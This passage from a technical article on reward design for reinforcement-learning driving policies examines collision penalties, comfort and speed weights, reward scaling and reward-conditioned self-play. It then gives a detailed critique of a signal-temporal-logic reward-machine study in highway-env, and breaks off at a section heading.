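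*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* replies that training can start from a policy that already drives well, or that the collision penalty can start small and rise to its true value as the policy improves. The researchers argue that the true reward describes the task and should not depend on the driver's skill. The smaller penalty is only a temporary training aid, and once it ends, the best policy is the one the true reward defines. They did not test this and left a demonstration to future work.

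The objection has good experimental support. In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024) trained a simulated truck to cover 2.2 km of highway with a reward in euros. Completing the trip earned 2.78 euros, a collision cost 1,000, and the reward also subtracted the cost of electricity and the driver's time. The truck learned to drive slowly, averaging 2.39 m/s, and only 3.6% of trips reached the destination. When the researchers multiplied the revenue for completing the trip by 36, the truck averaged 18.24 m/s and 98.8% of trips reached the destination.

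The crawling truck crashed or left the road on 3% of its trips, compared with 0.8% for the faster truck with the inflated revenue. Leaving aside penalties for near collisions and lane changes, the crawling truck lost about 37 euros per trip by the original accounting, and the faster truck lost about 9. Crawling was therefore not the best response to the reward, and the truck had failed to learn a better one.

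But standing still for the full 500 seconds would have cost only about 7 euros, less than either truck lost. With the original amounts, driving beats standing still only if the truck covers at least roughly 300 km per crash, and the faster truck managed about 270. Raising the penalty gradually can get a car through early training, but the policy must be safer than this threshold by the time the penalty reaches its full value. Otherwise standing still becomes the better choice again, and further training should push the car towards it. Even 300 km per crash is lenient by human standards, and the 1,000-euro penalty covers only the owner's share of an insurance claim, not injuries to other people.

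Pathare and colleagues also trained in stages and found no particular advantage. This does not count against the reply, because their stages introduced energy costs and revenue one after the other, while the collision penalty was 1,000 euros from the start.

In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) ramped up the penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving over the first 2% of training to stop the car from settling on standing still. The policy later drove two real vehicles for 17.3 km on a test track without human intervention, at up to 33.6 km/h. The ramp did not prevent the car from learning to drive, but the result doesn't show how much it contributed, because the training also relied on other design choices, including a reward built around progress. The test distance is also too short to establish a human-level crash rate.

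*SAFER* (2026) gives some indirect support to the idea of starting from a competent policy. It describes a planner that improves on a policy trained to imitate driving. After one round of retraining, collisions with vehicles fell from 20.6 to 16.0 per 100 km and those with pedestrians from 8.8 to 5.5. The more cautious car became blocked in 11.0% of episodes, up from 6.6%, but still completed 95% of the average route. It still had 21.5 collisions per 100 km, far too many for a human-level penalty to favour driving.

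Present evidence supports the reply as a way to get training started, but none of these experiments raises the penalty to a human-level value and ends with a car that still drives.

### A reward used only for training

A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, and a designer can judge the finished policy by its crash rate instead of its return. The reward may therefore only need to produce good driving, whatever collision risk its weights would justify on paper. The self-play policy of Cornelisse and colleagues supports this view. If each trip ended at the first collision, the rewards for three successes would offset the penalties for four crashes, yet the trained cars rarely collided. In most of their scenes, a collision probably doesn't help a car reach its goal, so even a small penalty is enough to discourage it.

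The collision penalty can be zero if other reward terms discourage danger. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) removed the penalty and kept a reward based on how a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, assesses the scene. Of the methods compared without the penalty, this one had the lowest rate of what the paper calls extreme collisions, although others navigated as well or better.

The size of the penalty matters more when taking a risk earns reward. Cornelisse and colleagues found higher collision rates among cars with distant goals, which tried to squeeze past others before their nine seconds ran out. The researchers also estimate that their cars crash about once every 30 minutes. At 50 km/h, that would be one crash per 25 km, about a thousand times the rate in the San Francisco figure.

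Overtaking in highway-env is a risk of this kind. The reward does not need to match human risk tolerance if a researcher wants to see how behaviour changes with the weights. But if the reward makes an 8% crash risk worth taking for one more second at full speed, longer training will not teach the car to avoid that risk.

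## Experiments that changed the weights

The break-even calculations show which policy is best under a given reward, but training does not always produce that policy. To learn what a weight does in practice, researchers change it, retrain the car and measure how it drives. In most of these experiments, behaviour moved in the direction the calculations predict, but the size of the effect was harder to predict. In one case, a weight of 0.00075 removed most of a car's lurching, while in another, a completely different reward changed the success rate by only a few percentage points.

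### Comfort against safety on a highway ramp

Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the weight on jerk and kept the rest of the reward fixed. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as lurching. They trained a car in SUMO to join a highway from an on-ramp. The policy controls only the car's acceleration, ten times a second, from 100 metres before the merging point to 100 metres after it. They used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a relative of DQN that outputs a continuous value, here an acceleration, instead of choosing from a short list of actions.

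The car gains 1 point for a successful merge and loses 1 for a collision or 0.5 for a stop. It loses smaller amounts for making the vehicle behind it brake or for failing to settle midway between its neighbours. The jerk deduction at each step is the jerk weight multiplied by the jerk and divided by 3 m/s³, the researchers' limit for comfort. They tried jerk weights from 0 to 0.015. For each one they trained a policy for 1.5 million steps and then tested it for another 1.5 million, or roughly 19,000 merges.

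At jerk penalty weights up to 0.00075, the car had no collisions in testing. At 0.00075 the average jerk was 1.52 m/s³, 73% below the 5.68 m/s³ of a car with no jerk penalty. At higher weights collisions became more frequent, and jerk fell only a little further. The researchers describe one collision at the highest weight, in which the car slowed to let a vehicle on the main road pass, but not enough, and hit it. They suspect that the heavy jerk penalty discouraged the firmer braking the car needed.

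The jerk penalty applies at every step, and a merge lasts about 79 steps, so even a weight of 0.015 can add up to more than the collision penalty of 1. At that weight, a car as jerky as the unpenalised one would lose about 2.2 points per merge. A successful merge scores only 2 points more than a collision, so smoother driving can be worth some risk of a crash. At a weight of 0.00075, the same driving would lose only 0.11 points. The car still gains by driving more smoothly, but too little to justify much risk of a collision.

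The exact threshold is less certain than the pattern. Lin and colleagues warn that DDPG can settle on a different imperfect policy each time it runs, which is why, they say, their results do not change smoothly with the weight. A second set of runs might place the first collisions at a different weight. No collisions in 19,000 merges is also compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 6,000. Vehicles on the main road also helped prevent collisions, because they could brake at up to 9 m/s² when the car cut in too closely.

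### Adding a reward for speed

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared two highway-env policies whose rewards differed by one term. Both were trained with DQN for 200,000 steps on the simulator's default road. The first reward only deducted 1 for a collision, while the second also added 0.5 for high speed. The researchers tested policies in 500 random episodes of up to 40 seconds.

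The car with the speed reward averaged 29.0 m/s, close to the maximum of 30, and its episodes lasted 33.6 seconds on average. If the risk of a crash was the same in every second, about 30% of the episodes ended in one. The researchers also built a combined policy that normally drives fast but switches to the collision-only policy, which has no reward for speed, when it forecasts that the nearest vehicle will be too close, allowing for forecasting error. The combined policy averaged 24.2 m/s and 38.7 seconds, which by the same estimate means about 6% of episodes ended in a crash. Switching to the safer policy therefore lowered the average speed by almost 5 m/s and prevented most of the crashes.

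The researchers then raised the car's maximum speed without retraining either policy.

| Speeds available in the test | Policy with speed reward | Switching policy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 m/s, as in training | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s |
| 20 to 40 m/s | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s |
| 20 to 50 m/s | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

The first policy had learned to drive about as fast as the car allowed. It often avoided crashing at 30 m/s, but at 36 m/s the average episode ended after 13 seconds. Its reward weights were the same in all three rows, so a crash rate measured for one set of weights applies only to the car and traffic used in that measurement.

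Neither car could drive slower than 20 m/s, so neither could freeze as cars in other simulators sometimes do.

If the weight on speed is too small, a car that can stop may drive very slowly or not move at all, as Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) warn in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*. They trained a car for a three-lane freeway, in SUMO and in a simpler simulator of their own, using double DQN, a version of DQN less prone to overestimating returns. Their reward consists entirely of penalties. Each second the car loses 0.5 times the square of the difference between its speed and its desired speed, 20 for a collision, up to 1 for being close to another vehicle in its lane, and small amounts for accelerating and changing lanes. They chose these weights by trial and error. They give no figures to support the warning about speed, but the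 form of the reward makes it plausible.

A stationary car on a clear stretch of road incurs only the speed penalty. If its desired speed is 20 m/s, this penalty is 200 points per second at a weight of 0.5, which is ten times the penalty for a collision. At a weight of 0.005 it is 2 points per second, so driving at the desired speed is better than standing still only if the risk of a collision is below about 10% per second. A car at the start of training may well exceed that risk.

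The weights in this reward are also hard to compare directly because the speed difference is squared. The collision weight is forty times the speed weight, but driving 6.3 m/s below the desired speed for one second incurs about the same penalty as a collision. Neither of these studies measured the effect of a lane preference. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues later did so by varying a penalty for driving outside the right-hand lane.

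### The same reward at a hundred times the size

Raising only the collision penalty changes its ratio to the other rewards and also makes the numbers that the network has to learn larger. In *Automated Vehicle's behavior decision making using deep reinforcement learning and high-fidelity simulation*, Ye, Zhang and Sun (2018) changed the size of these numbers without changing the ratio. They used DDPG to train a car to follow another vehicle along 2 km of single-lane highway in VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator.

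Their normalised reward deducts 1 for a collision or for reversing, 0.8 for an uncomfortable change in acceleration and 0.5 for crawling when the vehicle in front is far away. In all other cases the car receives

v/80 − d/100

where v is its speed in km/h and d is the gap in metres. Training with this reward settled after about 800 episodes. The car kept a proper distance, rarely braked sharply and drove 7.9% faster on average than a car that followed the Intelligent Driver Model.

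The researchers then multiplied every reward and penalty by 100. The best policy stayed the same, but the car learned almost nothing. They traced the failure to the size of the training steps. DDPG uses one network to estimate returns and another to choose actions. Training adjusts each parameter of the first network by

2 · learning rate · (target − estimate) · slope

where the target is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and the slope measures how strongly the estimate responds to that parameter. With the normalised reward, returns have an upper limit of about 56. After multiplication the limit is 5,600, while a new network typically starts with estimates near zero. The errors are then a hundred times larger, and so are the steps.

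Steps of that size can do permanent damage. The network that estimates returns uses units called ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. One very large step can make a unit's input negative in every traffic situation, so that it always outputs zero. Its slope is then also zero, so training can no longer correct it. The network that chooses actions uses a function called tanh, which is almost flat near its extremes of −1 and 1. A large step can push its output to one extreme, so that the car always accelerates or always brakes, and later corrections hardly change the output.

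Ye and colleagues tested this explanation by cutting the learning rate to 1% of its original value. They also regularised the network that chooses actions by including its parameters in the quantity that training minimises. Training with the large reward then settled after about 700 episodes, with results similar to those of the normalised version. They made both changes together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

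The same mechanism may explain another of their failures, in which a car trained with an earlier reward always accelerated until it hit the vehicle in front. The reward did not favour this behaviour, because returns in training were always negative, while a car that kept following at less than two seconds' distance would have earned something at every step. The researchers blame a mismatch in size between reward and penalty, which they say made the training steps too large. But the penalties and the deduction for the gap were identical to those in the reward they had multiplied by 100, and only the credit for speed differed, so the overall size of the numbers could account for both results.

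Some newer training methods are less sensitive to reward size. The Adam optimiser, which Makantasis and colleagues used, divides each step by the recent size of the corrections, so larger rewards do not lead to proportionally larger steps. Many PPO programs also rescale their estimates of how much better an action was than expected. With either method, the network still has to learn to predict larger returns, which can take longer.

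Highway-env normalises rewards to keep them from becoming too large, but this can shrink the differences between them too much. With the default weights, the normalised reward for driving at 30 m/s is 0.27 higher than for 20 m/s. Raising the collision penalty to 100 reduces the difference to 0.004, while returns approach 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. A car trained with that penalty may drive slowly because slow driving is best or because its network cannot learn such a small advantage for speed, and testing the finished policy would not show which.

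### Weights that made little difference

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that trying different combinations of weights had only a minor effect on a planner for urban driving, which was tested on a set of difficult scenarios based on recorded traffic. The planner generates 128 possible paths for the next four seconds, predicts how other road users will respond and scores each path for collisions, distance to others, progress and comfort. It is not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Removing a term from the score reduced performance noticeably, and removing the progress term reduced it most. Removing the collision terms did more damage in scenarios that required lane changes than in the first set. The order in which the planner updated its own car and the others also mattered much more than the weights.

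The researchers kept the weights within ratios they considered reasonable and never weighted comfort above progress. Within such a range, the same path may often keep the highest score. In the invented example of the bold and timid policies, the bold one also stayed ahead when the collision penalty rose from 1 to 10. Setting a weight to zero is a much larger change. A planner that chooses from ready-made paths is also less likely to respond in an extreme way to unusual weights than a trained policy, which can learn to stand still if that earns more reward.

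A weight also has little effect if the quantity it multiplies barely changes during training. Huang and colleagues trained three more highway policies with extra penalties based on the uncertainty of the distance forecast, hoping to make the car more careful in unfamiliar situations. At the usual speeds, these cars drove at 28.8 to 29.4 m/s and lasted 33.2 to 34.4 seconds. A car with the same information but no such penalties drove at 29.4 m/s and lasted 32.2 seconds. The researchers suggest that the uncertainty was always small in training, so the car never learned what to do when it was large. When they raised the maximum speed to 40 m/s, the three cars with penalties lasted 13 to 18 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the one without.

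The collision penalty can lose its effect in the same way if the simulator prevents collisions. SUMO has safety checks that can hold a vehicle to a safe speed or block a dangerous lane change. If these checks stopped every crash, collision penalties of 1 and 1,000 would produce identical rewards, so a sweep would show no difference. The policy might also come to depend on the checks and crash without them.

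Makantasis and colleagues avoided most of this problem by leaving SUMO's safety mechanisms on for the other cars and off for the learning car, which also meant that any collision was caused by the learning car. The one exception was a rule that filtered out obviously undesirable lane changes, such as those that would cause an immediate collision, in both training and testing. The policy therefore never had to learn to avoid them from its reward.

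*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds a stronger safety layer to a highway-env car. A PPO policy, based on a small language model that reads a description of the traffic, decides whether to change lanes. A separate planner then chooses the acceleration and steering that keep the car at set distances from other vehicles. The planner can violate these distances for a penalty, because dense traffic sometimes makes it impossible to keep them all. The researchers' own reward has terms for speed, overtaking, lane changes, near misses and collisions. In one experiment they replaced it with highway-env's default, and in another they lowered the planner's penalty for violating the distances. The table gives the share of 30-second drives that the car completed.

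| Test road | Original design | Default highway-env reward | Lower cost for breaking distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lanes, density 2.0 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 90% |
| Five lanes, density 2.5 | 92.5% | 85% | 87.5% |
| Five lanes, density 3.0 | 80% | 80% | 77.5% |

Replacing the entire reward reduced success by at most 7.5 percentage points, about as much as changing one weight in the planner. Lowering that weight also made the car 0.7 to 1.1 m/s faster, so the planner, instead of the reward, now set part of the trade-off between speed and safety. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with forty test drives on each road. If so, the largest difference in the table is three drives and could easily be chance.

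The lane changes are harder to explain. The original reward gives a bonus of 0.4 for many lane changes, and the default gives none. On the four-lane road, the car trained with the original reward changed lanes more often than the one trained with the default, 3.3 times per drive compared with 2.0. On the five-lane roads it changed lanes less often, 9.2 times compared with 12.6 at the lower density and 8.3 compared with 12.5 at the higher one. This may be partly because the original reward also discourages very frequent changes. The comparison replaces all the reward terms at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

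### One policy for many weights

Training a separate policy for each set of reward weights is slow, and random differences between runs affect the results. A reward-conditioned policy avoids both problems because it is trained once, on many sets of weights. At the start of each episode, the training program draws random weights for each car, uses them to calculate that car's reward, and gives them to the network as inputs alongside the positions of other vehicles. After training, a researcher can set the weights to any values within the training range and observe how the policy drives.

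Both 2026 studies that tested this idea concern urban driving. Sisask and colleagues trained their cars by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and drew most of the weights independently for each car.

| Reward term | Range of the weight |
|---|---|
| Hitting another vehicle | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a red light | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating or braking at more than 3 m/s², per 0.1 s | 0 to 0.01 |
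| Keeping to the lane centre, per 0.1 s | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Pointing along the lane, per 0.1 s | 0.000025 to 0.025 |

The program also drew a preferred lane position for each car, up to 0.3 metres to either side of the centre. For the last two weights in the table, it took half of its draws from the lowest tenth of the range, so that very small weights were common.

These ranges include some drivers who are penalised less for crashing than for avoiding a crash. Braking to a stop from 10 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds and incurs a discomfort penalty of up to 0.25 points. For a car with a collision weight of 0.1, the penalty for hitting another vehicle at that speed is 0.2 points. The researchers want these careless drivers in the traffic because they give the other cars practice with a wide range of behaviour.

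To check whether the weights had worked, the researchers recorded events during the last 10% of the training run for one of their two networks. Cars hit the road edge more often when the weight for doing so was low, but above a weight of about 0.25 the frequency no longer changed. The researchers suggest that beyond very low weights a car has little to gain from touching the edge, so a larger penalty has no further effect. The frequency did not drop further even at 0.5, where hitting the edge begins to end the drive and the effective penalty jumps.

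Collisions between vehicles followed a similar pattern. Pairs in which both cars had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. At least one car with such a low weight was involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs included one. The other car's weight made little difference, perhaps because a careful driver can't always avoid a careless one. A car's position in its lane followed its preferred position closely, except near the right-hand limit, where there was probably not always enough room.

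This is stronger evidence about weights than separate training runs provide, because the careless and careful cars shared one network and the same streets, and each car received its weight at random. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that two of their policies differed because one training run had gone better than the other. However, the results for the careless and careful cars come from traffic during training, not from a separate test.

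When Sisask and colleagues tested their cars in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, with all the penalties set to their maximum, the cars still ran red lights. The researchers examined 110 violations and attributed about 84% to the car having already crossed the stop line when the light turned red, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training reward did not. In the other 16%, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, since the line covers only the lane that enters the junction. A larger penalty would not prevent this, because the car never incurs the penalty.

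Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, drew ten weights for each car in each episode. After training, they fixed three combinations of weights, which they called aggressive, normal and cautious. They tested each on 1,000 difficult situations selected from recorded traffic, such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across oncoming traffic. The surrounding cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model.

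In this test, the aggressive car crashed most often, as intended, but the cautious car crashed no less often than the normal one. The normal car was also by far the most comfortable. The aggressive car changed lanes and overtook frequently, which threw passengers sideways. The cautious car constantly braked and adjusted its speed to stay under a low speed limit and keep a large gap to the vehicle ahead.

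Cautious cars also hindered a rule-based planner that Distelzweig and colleagues placed among cars of each type. They scored each of the planner's drives from 0 to 100, giving zero if it caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal. The planner averaged 20.8 among aggressive cars, 14.0 among normal ones and 8.4 among cautious ones, which tended to yield and block its way. The settings are named relative to each other, and the aggressive cars stayed closest to the paths that human drivers had taken in the same situations, averaging 5.4 metres away, compared with 6.0 for the normal cars and 14.1 for the cautious ones.

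The researchers also trained policies with fixed weights under two rewards. The simpler reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and the other added terms for comfort and lane position. The policies rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves. Among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the policy trained with the simpler reward caused about ten times as many collisions, and longer training did not reliably reduce the number. The increase was even larger for the policy trained with the additional terms. This poor performance in unfamiliar traffic is one reason to train with many kinds of driver.

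Reward conditioning still requires the designer to choose numbers. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that instead of tuning one set of weights, the designer has to choose the distribution from which to draw them. The method can also require a lot of training. GigaFlow, the 2025 self-play system on which both studies model their approach, trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Someone also has to pick the weights for the finished car, unless constrained training replaces the collision weight with a stated limit on crashes.

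## A study that varied penalties and tracked written driving requirements

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues wrote their driving requirements as logical formulas and measured how often cars trained in highway-env satisfied them, whereas most of the experiments described so far judged a car by averages, such as its speed or its collision rate. Cars penalized more harshly for staying out of the right-hand lane satisfied the right-lane formula more often, but a car can satisfy that formula and still spend most of an episode in other lanes.

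### Signal temporal logic

The formulas are written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. Its simplest statements are inequalities, such as "speed is above 25 m/s". "Not", "and" and "or" combine these statements, and two operators extend them over time. "Always[0,10]" means a statement holds at every step from now until ten steps ahead, and "eventually[0,10]" means it holds at at least one of them. Both end points count, so each operator covers eleven observations.

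Every formula also has a robustness, a number that measures by how much the formula holds or fails. For "speed is above 25", the robustness is the speed minus 25. "Always" takes the lowest value in its interval, "eventually" takes the highest, and "not" reverses the sign. A short invented trace shows the calculation.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 23 | 26 | 28 | 27 | 24 |
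| Speed minus 25 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Over the whole trace, "always above 25" has a robustness of −2 and fails, while "eventually above 25" has a robustness of 3 and holds. The operators can also be nested, as in "eventually[0,2] always[0,2] above 25", which requires three observations in a row above 25 somewhere in the trace. The lowest robustness values in the three possible windows are −2, 1 and −1. The highest of these is 1, so the formula holds, and it would still hold if every recorded speed were 0.9 m/s too high.

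Robustness can serve as a reward, but a car can have high average robustness and still fail often. Suppose one car beats the 25 m/s requirement by 5 m/s in 60% of episodes and misses it by 1 m/s in the rest. Another always beats it by 1 m/s. The first car has the higher average robustness, 2.6 compared with 1, although it fails in 40% of episodes. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, therefore train to maximize the probability of satisfying a formula and use average robustness only as an additional measure. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues likewise judge their cars by the satisfaction rate, the share of test episodes in which a formula holds.

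### Rewards that depend on the past

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. A penalty for spending ten steps outside the right lane breaks this assumption, because two cars in the same position can receive different rewards if one has just left the right lane and the other has been outside it for ten steps.

A reward machine provides the missing memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of states with two rules. One rule selects the next state from the current state and the events that just occurred, and the other determines the reward. In their example, a program has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the program picks up the coffee. The program earns 1 point for reaching the office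 only if the machine is in the second state. Stepping on a decoration ends the task without a reward.

The same move into the office can therefore earn 1 or 0. If the policy's input includes both its surroundings and the machine's state, the reward again depends only on that input, and ordinary training algorithms apply. The machine's memory is finite. It can count to ten by using a separate state for each number, but Toro Icarte and colleagues note that it can't count events without limit.

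Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use STL formulas as the events. A separate program, called a monitor, checks the formulas as the car drives and signals the machine when one holds. The machine needs no states for counting, so it stays small. But the monitor now keeps the count, and the policy may not have access to it. A policy that observes only the traffic and the machine's state cannot distinguish between having left the right lane one step ago and nine steps ago, although staying out for two more steps would bring the penalty only in the second case.

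The same three researchers, Gómez-Ruiz, Donzé and Dang, acknowledged this problem in an earlier paper, *RLRom* (2025), which describes their tool for connecting an STL monitor to standard training programs. The tool can add the robustness of any formula, multiplied by a weight, to the reward, or include the robustness in what the policy observes. They warn that such additions easily make the reward depend on history the policy doesn't see, so they began with formulas that cover few or no future steps. Showing the policy the robustness of the ten-step lane formula would not fully solve the problem, because the robustness is the lowest value in the window, which is the same whether the car left the right lane one step ago or nine steps ago.

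The policy could instead observe the whole recent past, but this becomes impractical for long formulas. Each car in the 2026 experiment observes two coordinates and two velocities for itself and four other vehicles, which makes twenty numbers, so a formula that spans 101 observations would require 2,020. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid this by translating each formula into an automaton with a clock and giving the policy the automaton's current states and clock readings. They prove that any policy that earns the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In their simulated experiments, this method produced higher satisfaction rates than methods that use robustness as the reward.

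In another experiment by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, a cart has to balance a pole while it moves to a region on the left and then to one on the right, where it should stay. It earns 1 point per step at first, 2 points once it has reached the left region and 10 points in the right region. Some trained policies stayed on the left and scored around 800 points in most episodes, even though the reward per step was five times higher on the right. The researchers then added an STL formula that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs then eventually reached about 3,000 points. The rule can end an episode at step 400 at the earliest, and episodes last at most 500 steps, so a stuck cart loses no more than about 200 points.

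### The driving formulas

For the highway, the researchers wanted a car that avoids collisions, drives fast and prefers the right lane. They wrote these formulas, where x is a position along the road and y is a position across it.

| Name | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| danger | x < 0.1 and y < 0.1 for at least one of the four observed vehicles | Part of φ_tail |
| φ_tail | always[0,10] danger | Event formula |
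| φ_lazy | always[0,10] not (speed > 25) | Event formula |
| φ_left | always[0,10] not (own y > 0.6) | Event formula |
| φ_fast | eventually[0,85] always[0,15] (speed > 25) | Evaluation formula |
| φ_right | eventually[0,85] always[0,15] (own y > 0.6) | Evaluation formula |

Event formulas trigger transitions in the reward machine during training. They cover ten steps, so the monitor can determine whether they hold soon after the behaviour begins. Evaluation formulas cover 100 steps and serve only to judge the trained car.

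The position thresholds make sense in the simulator's default scaling, where 0.1 is 20 metres along the road or 1.6 metres across it. The centres of the four lanes then lie at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 from left to right, so a value above 0.6 identifies the rightmost lane. The speed threshold is in metres per second and equals the middle of the car's three target speeds, 25 m/s. A car that settles at that speed has a robustness of about zero, and only the top target speed, 30 m/s, clearly satisfies the speed requirement.

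The event φ_left distinguishes overtaking from lingering in the outer lanes, which highway-env's own lane reward cannot do because it depends only on the current lane. The car starts to lose that reward as soon as it pulls out to overtake. If one step lasts a second, φ_left allows about ten seconds outside the right lane without a penalty. In that time, a car travelling at 30 m/s gains 75 metres on a vehicle doing 22.5 m/s. It can start 43 metres behind the vehicle and finish 32 metres ahead, which is enough to overtake and return.

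The ten-step delay is less suitable for tailgating. A car travelling at 30 m/s that comes within 20 metres of a vehicle in its lane, measured between their centres, has about two seconds to brake or change lanes. If it does neither, it crashes long before φ_tail can hold. φ_tail can therefore discourage a car from following too closely for a long time, but a separate collision penalty would have to deter fast approaches.

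### The lane penalty

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues present the reward machine as a diagram. In the text, they explain that each transition carries a reward or a penalty, and that the car should earn nothing for high speed when close to a collision. They name one of the amounts, p_left, and report that "lower values" increased the satisfaction rate of φ_right. They do not define p_left or list the values they tried in the text.

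The value p_left is almost certainly a negative reward, so a lower value, such as −2 instead of −1, is a harsher penalty. If it were a positive amount that the machine subtracts, cars would have kept right more often when the penalty for leaving the right lane was milder. The researchers describe the result as consistent with the formulas and the machine, which makes sense only if p_left is the reward itself.

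The effect of a given p_left also depends on how often the machine applies the penalty, which the text does not specify. The machine could apply it at every step after the tenth outside the right lane, or apply it once and start a new count. With highway-env's default speed weight, driving at 30 m/s earns 0.3 more reward per step than following a vehicle at 22.5 m/s. Staying in a faster lane therefore stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 0.3 if it applies at every step, or 3.3 if it applies once every eleven steps. Both figures ignore discounting and the danger of driving faster, but they show that the same p_left could have a strong effect in one design and almost none in the other.

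It is also unclear from the text whether the machine's rewards and penalties replace the simulator's reward or add to it. The researchers mention only the speed and collision terms of that reward, not its lane term. In the code published by the Farama Foundation, the lane term depends on the lane the car is heading for, so a car gets the reward as soon as it starts to move right, whereas the formulas φ_left and φ_right use the car's actual position. If the researchers kept the built-in lane term, even a car with a p_left of zero had some incentive to keep right.

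### What happened when the penalty changed

The researchers tested the car in 100 episodes after every 100,000 of the 500,000 training steps and evaluated all the formulas each time, which gives about five measurements per training run. They report that performance improved with training at every setting, and that harsher values of p_left made the car satisfy φ_right more often.

The direction of this result is plausible, because the penalty applies to the behaviour that φ_right is meant to rule out. Its size is harder to judge. The researchers give no satisfaction rates, and with 100 test episodes a rate can shift by several percentage points by chance. They also do not state how many times they trained a car at each setting, although they report ten training runs for the cart and five for each setting of another task. They present the highway results to illustrate their method, not to measure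 how strongly the penalty acts.

The text gives no separate results for speed or collisions either. Its statement that all values led to improving performance is too general to show how the additional time in the right lane affected them. That additional time probably reduced speed somewhat, because a car that stays behind slower traffic in the right lane cannot exceed 25 m/s for long.

The satisfaction rate of φ_fast might not reflect that drawback. A car satisfies φ_fast with sixteen fast observations in a row, even if it follows slow traffic for the rest of the episode. It can also satisfy φ_fast and φ_right at different times, by driving fast in an outer lane and later slowly in the right one. High rates for both formulas would therefore not show that the car can drive fast and keep right at the same time.

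### What the right-lane formula leaves out

The formula φ_right holds if the car spends 16 consecutive observations out of 101 in the right lane, so the car can spend the other 85 (84% of the episode) elsewhere. This is a weaker requirement than the researchers' summary, "always in right lane eventually", suggests.

It can also fail for a car that hardly ever leaves the right lane. The table compares three invented drives with 101 observations each.

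| Drive | Share of observations in the right lane | φ_right | Number of times φ_left holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right lane for 16 observations, then another lane | 16% | Holds | 75 |
| 15 observations in the right lane, 1 outside, repeated | 94% | Fails | 0 |
| 10 observations outside, 1 in the right lane, repeated | 9% | Fails | 0 |

The first drive passes the evaluation even though it repeatedly triggers the event that training penalises. The other two never trigger that event but fail the evaluation, even though one of them is in the right lane almost all the time. These two drives are extreme cases, because real lane changes take longer than a single observation, but they show that avoiding φ_left and satisfying φ_right are different goals.

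The two goals are still related. Moving one observation from another lane into the right lane can never make φ_right fail or create a new φ_left event. Gómez-Ruiz and colleagues recommend this kind of link in their 2025 paper, which suggests rewarding local conditions that can only help the overall requirement. The link explains why a harsher p_left would tend to raise the satisfaction rate. It does not guarantee an increase, because a policy could avoid the penalty with visits to the right lane that are too short to satisfy φ_right.

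The starting position also makes a satisfaction rate harder to interpret. By default, highway-env starts the car in a random lane, which is the rightmost one in about a quarter of episodes. A policy that never changed lanes and always survived the first fifteen steps would satisfy φ_right in about 25% of episodes without learning to prefer the right lane.

### Vehicles in other lanes

The danger formula is meant to be true when a vehicle is in front of the car and too close, but as printed it also applies to vehicles in lanes to the left. In highway-env's default observation, the positions of other vehicles are relative to the learning car, and y increases to the right. A vehicle in the same lane has a y of about 0, one in the next lane to the right has 0.25 and one in the next lane to the left has −0.25. The condition y < 0.1 therefore excludes only vehicles to the right.

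By this definition, a car in the leftmost lane is in danger only when it is close to a vehicle in its own lane, while a car in the rightmost lane is in danger whenever any observed vehicle is less than 20 metres ahead in any of the four lanes. A car in the rightmost lane could therefore trigger φ_tail by driving beside a line of slower traffic, even if its own lane is empty ahead. If the software uses the formula as printed and the machine penalises φ_tail, the tailgating penalty discourages the car from keeping right and works against p_left.

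Replacing y with its absolute value would limit the formula to the car's own lane. The printed version may be an abbreviation of what the researchers programmed. The *RLRom* page on PyPI mentions a notebook with a highway-env case study, but it is unclear from the 2026 paper's text which version the researchers used to train the cars.

Empty rows in the observation could cause a similar error. When fewer than four other vehicles are in view, highway-env fills the remaining rows with zeros. The printed danger formula does not use the observation's flag for whether a vehicle is present, and an x and a y of 0 satisfy it, so a car on an open road would appear to be in constant danger. This would rarely matter in dense traffic.

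### Episodes that end early

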